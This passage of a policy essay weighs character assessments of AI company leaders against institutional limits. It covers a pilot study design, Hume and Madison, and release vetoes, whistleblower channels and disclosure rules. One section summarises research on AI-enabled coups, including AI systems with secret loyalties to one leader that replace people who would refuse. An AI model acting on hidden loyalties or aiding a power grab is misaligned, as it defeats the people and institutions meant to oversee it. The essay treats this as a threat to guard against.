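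A panel of 24 informants could have confidently repeated that story. The protocol offers some protection because assessors ask each informant what they saw. Assessors should also keep unsolicited material in a separate file and use it only if documents or a randomly chosen witness confirm it. Assessing all the leading companies' executives at the same time would make the results less useful to any one of them for attacking rivals.

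The assessor's funding is a subtler problem. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to work on AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, so an assessor who depended on them would struggle to look neutral about OpenAI, however careful the work. Thomas suggests that each candidate for an independent seat on his regulator's board should need majority support from both the industry's representatives and the independent members. A similar rule could help here by giving OpenAI and Anthropic each a veto over the choice of assessor, so long as neither could veto the findings.

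Leaders will also learn what the assessment rewards. An executive might make fewer promises with deadlines, move awkward conversations from email to the phone, and treat likely informants more warmly. Assessors can limit this by concentrating on the years before they announced the method, and by noting when a leader who used to make clear commitments starts making vague ones.

Some of this performance would be welcome. Forethought expects tracking public figures' reliability to help mainly because they will know that someone will check. If a chief executive corrects a wrong number only because an assessor may find it, her board still gets the right number. But her record then becomes weaker evidence of what she would do when nobody checks.

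### A pilot on ordinary executives

There are far too few AI leaders to test the protocol on, so the evidence would have to come from other executives. Companies owned by private equity firms would be a good source, because their investors already pay for assessments of executives and can give researchers access to board papers. A pilot might assess 100 executives using a shorter version of the protocol, with 12 interviews and about 150 hours of staff time per executive. At the same hourly rate, staff time alone would cost $4.5 million, more than the full assessment of ten AI leaders.

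The pilot could show within a year whether the method gives consistent results. For each of the first 40 executives, two teams would draw separate random samples from the same list of colleagues and work without contact with each other. If two informants' ratings of honesty correlate at 0.17, the average ratings from two panels of 12 should correlate at about 0.7, and a correlation near zero would be a good reason to stop.

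The same 40 executives could each nominate three referees. If the referees report the same acts as the random sample does, the expensive listing and sorting of colleagues is unnecessary. The pilot would also measure how many people refuse and how long the work takes, and these figures would replace the most doubtful assumptions in the budget.

Testing whether the ratings predict conduct would take about another two years. The researchers would seal the ratings, and people who hadn't seen them would check the same number of each executive's statements to the board. That number would need to be large. If 5% of statements are misleading on average, and executives' individual rates typically differ from that by 4 percentage points, then checking 40 statements per executive would measure those rates with a reliability of only about 0.58. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.23. With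 100 statements each, it would appear as about 0.26.

Even a pilot of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty. An observed correlation of 0.3 among 100 executives would be consistent with a true correlation from about 0.11 to 0.47. That would show that the ratings are of some use, but not whether they are much better than a good structured interview.

Executives have little reason to manipulate ratings that they know nobody will act on, so sealing every rating would make the pilot less realistic. The researchers could choose half of the companies at random and tell everyone there in advance that the board will see the results. If ratings in those companies are higher than in the others, or predict conduct less well, manipulation is a likely cause. If executives there also later make fewer misleading statements, the assessment may be deterring dishonesty. A pilot with a hundred executives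 could detect only large effects of this kind.

The researchers would also need a rule for what to do if they found serious fraud in a sealed case. They should tell the board, even though it would spoil that case for the study, and they should tell every executive about this rule before the pilot begins.

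## Judging people or limiting what they can do

Companies and governments could arrange their institutions so that a leader's character matters less, instead of waiting for a pilot study to show how well leaders can be assessed. Political writers have argued for such arrangements for centuries, when writing about kings and parliaments, and some people now make the same argument about AI.

### The argument for limits

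The argument has three premises: character is hard to know, power changes hands, and good people make mistakes.

In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, an essay from the 1740s, the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave". He admitted that this assumption is false, since most people are fairly honest in private life. But he argued that they behave worse in groups, because their own side approves of whatever helps it and they learn to ignore their opponents' complaints. He added that a body that votes by majority acts as selfishly as its majority, even if the other members are honest.

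The maxim applies even if most leaders are good, as long as nobody can reliably tell which ones are bad. The evidence on character ratings mostly suggests that nobody can.

James Madison warned in *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of his essays defending the proposed US constitution, that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." An assessment of one person does not cover the successors who will inherit the powers of the job.

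Madison also wrote that nobody is allowed to judge his own case, because his interest would bias his judgment even if he stayed honest. A chief executive who decides whether her company's model is safe is in that position, since the company's revenue depends on her answer. She may sincerely find the reassuring test results more convincing than the worrying ones, and an honesty rating wouldn't reveal that bias.

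Hume thought history showed that well-designed institutions can work well even when ordinary people run them. In another of his *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, he described how the republic of Genoa was always in turmoil while the Bank of St. George, run by the same men, was a model of integrity for several generations. He attributed the difference to the bank's rules. But Hume took the story from historians, and running a bank may be easier than governing a quarrelsome city.

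Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part in a coup. The main dangers they describe are systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with built-in secret loyalties, and leaders with exclusive access to the strongest systems. Most of their proposals would restrain any leader, good or bad. For example, they propose that AI systems refuse to help with a coup and that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties.

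Madison noticed in 1787 that the need for accomplices protects against plots, because people with dishonorable plans distrust one another, and this hampers them more when more people have to agree. If AI reduces the number of people a plotter needs, the case for other limits gets stronger, but the character of the few people still involved also matters more.

### The reply

Madison wanted both limits and good leaders. In *The Federalist 57* (1788), he wrote that a constitution should first find wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He thought frequent elections were the best precaution, because politicians would have to think about losing power before it had changed them. In a speech on June 20, 1788, he said, "No theoretical checks—no form of government can render us secure" if the people have no virtue. He was relying on voters to choose well, whereas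 a couple of dozen founders, trustees and directors choose the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI.

People also write the rules, apply them and get around them. Hume conceded that a free constitution can lead to terrible crimes if the people who designed it lacked skill or honesty. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that AI companies' own safety frameworks often left it unclear how much risk would make them stop. Anthropic's framework also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was pulling ahead. Someone has to decide when such a condition applies, so that person's honesty matters.

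Even Hume's favorite example of a balanced government needed some honest people. The House of Commons controlled the king's money and could have taken all his power, and nobody outside the Commons could have stopped it. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had many well-paid offices to give to members of the Commons. But he said the Crown won votes with these offices with help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house."

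Limits also fail if nobody can enforce them against the person at the top. Hume accepted that absolute governments depend heavily on who rules. He wrote that France suffered oppression and rebellion under Henry III, while the same form of government worked well under Henry IV. A company whose founders can outlast the directors' objections is closer to France under either Henry than to the Bank of St. George. Legal power isn't always enough either. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

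Political scientists have studied a similar choice in elections. James Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), distinguished between selecting good politicians and punishing poor performance. These aims can conflict. A board may threaten to dismiss a chief executive if she lies, but once she has lied, it may still think her better than any available replacement and keep her. If she expects this, the threat won't deter her. The aims don't conflict if the lie convinces the board that someone else would do better, because dismissing her then serves both.

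*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models politicians who are either good, and always make an effort, or opportunists, who may shirk. Voters see how the incumbent performs and decide whether to replace them. Where incentives can work well, the result can be lasting effort or some permanent shirking. Where incentives work badly, opportunists never fully behave, and choosing good politicians matters more. This suggests that character matters most where good conduct is hardest to reward. But unlike the voters in the model, people who deal with a founder often can't observe the founder's performance or replace them.

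The reply shows that limits depend on some people being honest, above all those who tell the enforcers what is going on. But limits still require less information about people than character judgments do, so the reply doesn't refute the argument for them.

### A release that the safety staff oppose

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model when its safety staff find that users can get it to help attack hospital computers. The staff want two more months to fix this. The chief executive thinks they are exaggerating, and a competitor is releasing its own model next week.

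A character assessment can help the directors decide how far to rely on the chief executive's account, though it can't show which side is right about the model. If she has played down bad test results before, they should ask for the full results and hear from the staff directly. But this is a single decision, and ratings of character predict single acts poorly.

A veto gives the decision to people with less to gain from the release, but its rules can change the outcome. Suppose one member of a five-person committee is absent and the others split two to two. The release goes ahead if the committee needs a majority to block it, but waits if the company needs the committee's approval.

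Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring approval at major steps, such as a model's first use inside the organization. The technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough), and a board of technical experts would have to accept it by more than a simple majority. She designed this for a hypothetical US government project with no domestic competitors. A company would lose customers while it waited for approval, so its directors would be under more pressure to approve a weak safety case.

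Whistleblower protection helps the committee learn what the staff know. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers channels where someone has to resolve a disagreement, not just record it. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews an employee's technical objection. For her AI project, she proposes letting a representative present the objection so that the employee can stay anonymous.

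The legal protections have gaps. The US law covering government contractors protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees who work on catastrophic risks at the largest AI developers, but it also requires a specific and substantial danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help the staff in this example, who suspect that the model is dangerous but can't be sure.

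Staff could also be allowed to impose a short delay. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line. Extending the pause would need approval from someone more senior. A similar rule for releases might give the committee two days to look at the evidence. An employee could misuse the rule to help a competitor, but would delay the release by only two days.

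A duty to disclose staff objections would let outsiders respond to them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a new frontier model, and forbids materially false statements about such risks. It doesn't require them to reveal that staff objected. If a company had to publish the objection a week before release, hospitals could prepare and regulators could ask questions. Disclosure on the day of release would mostly help people work out afterward who was to blame. In either case, the notice would have to leave out details that would help attackers.

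These measures work better together because a committee can't veto what it doesn't know about. Mira Murati's disputed account of the GPT-4 Turbo safety review illustrates how a false statement could keep a model from reaching the reviewers.

A rough calculation shows how much the committee's veto depends on the chief executive's honesty. Suppose the committee blocks 80% of dangerous releases if she reports the staff's findings accurately but only 20% if she misleads it, and that one chief executive in five would mislead it. Suppose also that staff can report directly to the committee, and that this corrects a misleading account half the time. Finally, suppose the board screens candidates with the strict form of the weaker character assessment described earlier, which flags 25% of untrustworthy people and 10% of trustworthy ones, and appoints only those who pass.

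| Arrangement | Dangerous releases the committee blocks |
|---|---|
| Committee relies on the chief executive | 68% |
| With a character assessment | 70% |
| With a direct line from the staff | 74% |
| With both | 75% |

The direct line does better than the assessment as long as it corrects at least one misleading account in seven. That result doesn't depend on the invented 80% and 20% figures. A direct line is also much cheaper than a $545,000 assessment, so a company should set one up first. The assessment is more useful for misconduct that no safety employee would see, such as a secret promise to an investor.

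### Who could act on an assessment

Boards can do the most with an assessment, especially before they appoint someone. They can choose another candidate, shorten the contract or require the appointee to give the directors original documents instead of summaries. After the appointment, they can check her statements more often. Removing her is much harder, particularly if the staff or the government want her to stay.

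The people who appoint directors and trustees could use assessments in the same way. Assessing these candidates is probably a better use of the money than repeatedly assessing a well-known chief executive. Hardly anyone outside the company has examined them, and their honesty matters most when they have to overrule somebody powerful.

Large investors have influence before they invest, when they can ask for a board seat, access to the company's records or an independent safety committee. Ordinary shareholders in a founder-controlled company can do little except sell their shares to someone else.

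Even without a legal fitness test, a regulator could use confirmed misconduct to decide which companies' safety claims to check most closely. It should be much more reluctant to use colleagues' ratings, because a company could reasonably object to extra inspections based on opinions.

Companies compete hard for the best researchers, so applicants have more influence than their position suggests. A researcher who reads that a chief executive misreported safety tests can work elsewhere or ask for a written right to raise concerns with the board. But if the most careful applicants all stay away, the company will have fewer people likely to object to a dangerous release. A public summary would do more good if it helped applicants negotiate than if it only scared them off.

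Voters can't dismiss a chief executive, but they can press legislators for disclosure rules, whistleblower protection or a fitness test. Evidence that a leader deceived her board might persuade voters that such laws are necessary. It might also persuade them that the problem is one bad leader, even though a successor would have the same powers.

### Favorable reports and the people who write them

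A favorable character assessment can do harm if it leads a board to relax its other checks. Security officials made this mistake with the polygraph when they treated a passing result as enough to clear someone.

Suppose one in five candidates would mislead the board, and the board's ordinary checks catch half of those who do. Without an assessment, 10% of the leaders it appoints would mislead it undetected. If the board appoints only people who pass the weaker assessment, about 17% would still mislead it, and about 8.6% would do so undetected if the checks stayed the same. But if the board relaxes and its checks catch only a quarter of those who mislead it, about 13% would go undetected. Once the checks catch fewer than about 42%, the board is worse off than it would be with its ordinary checks and no assessment.

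If an assessment caught 80% of untrustworthy people and cleared 90% of trustworthy ones, only about 5% of those who passed would mislead the board, so the board could drop its checks and still be better off. No existing method is known to be that accurate. Dropping the checks would also give the leader more opportunities to lie, and some people who were honest under supervision might take them. A simple safeguard is for the board to decide in advance that it can add checks after a bad report but can't remove any after a good one.

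Someone also has to judge the assessors. In *Federalist 51*, Madison argued that members of one branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another or setting their pay. By that standard, a chief executive should not choose her assessor or control the assessor's fee. Madison also considered a self-appointed authority a "precarious security", because nothing ensures that it will act justly. That concern applies to trustees who choose their own successors, and would apply to a permanent panel of character assessors that did the same.

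A panel that assesses AI leaders could be modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. Several institutions share the choice of the board's members. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the president appoints up to five members, the Senate has to confirm them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. Finding members for an AI panel may be difficult, because few people know the industry well and have no friends or investments in it.

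Assessors don't need to be unusually virtuous if other people can check their work. A second team could repeat one assessment in ten, chosen at random after the first team has finished. The second team might make the same mistakes, but the first would find it harder to get away with carelessness or favoritism.

It would also help if the assessors didn't decide what happens to the leader. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the people who estimate an AI project's risks be separate from those who decide what to do about them, because people who prefer a particular decision can distort their estimates to fit it. Character assessors could similarly report what a leader did and how sure they are of it, and leave the board to decide whether she keeps her job.
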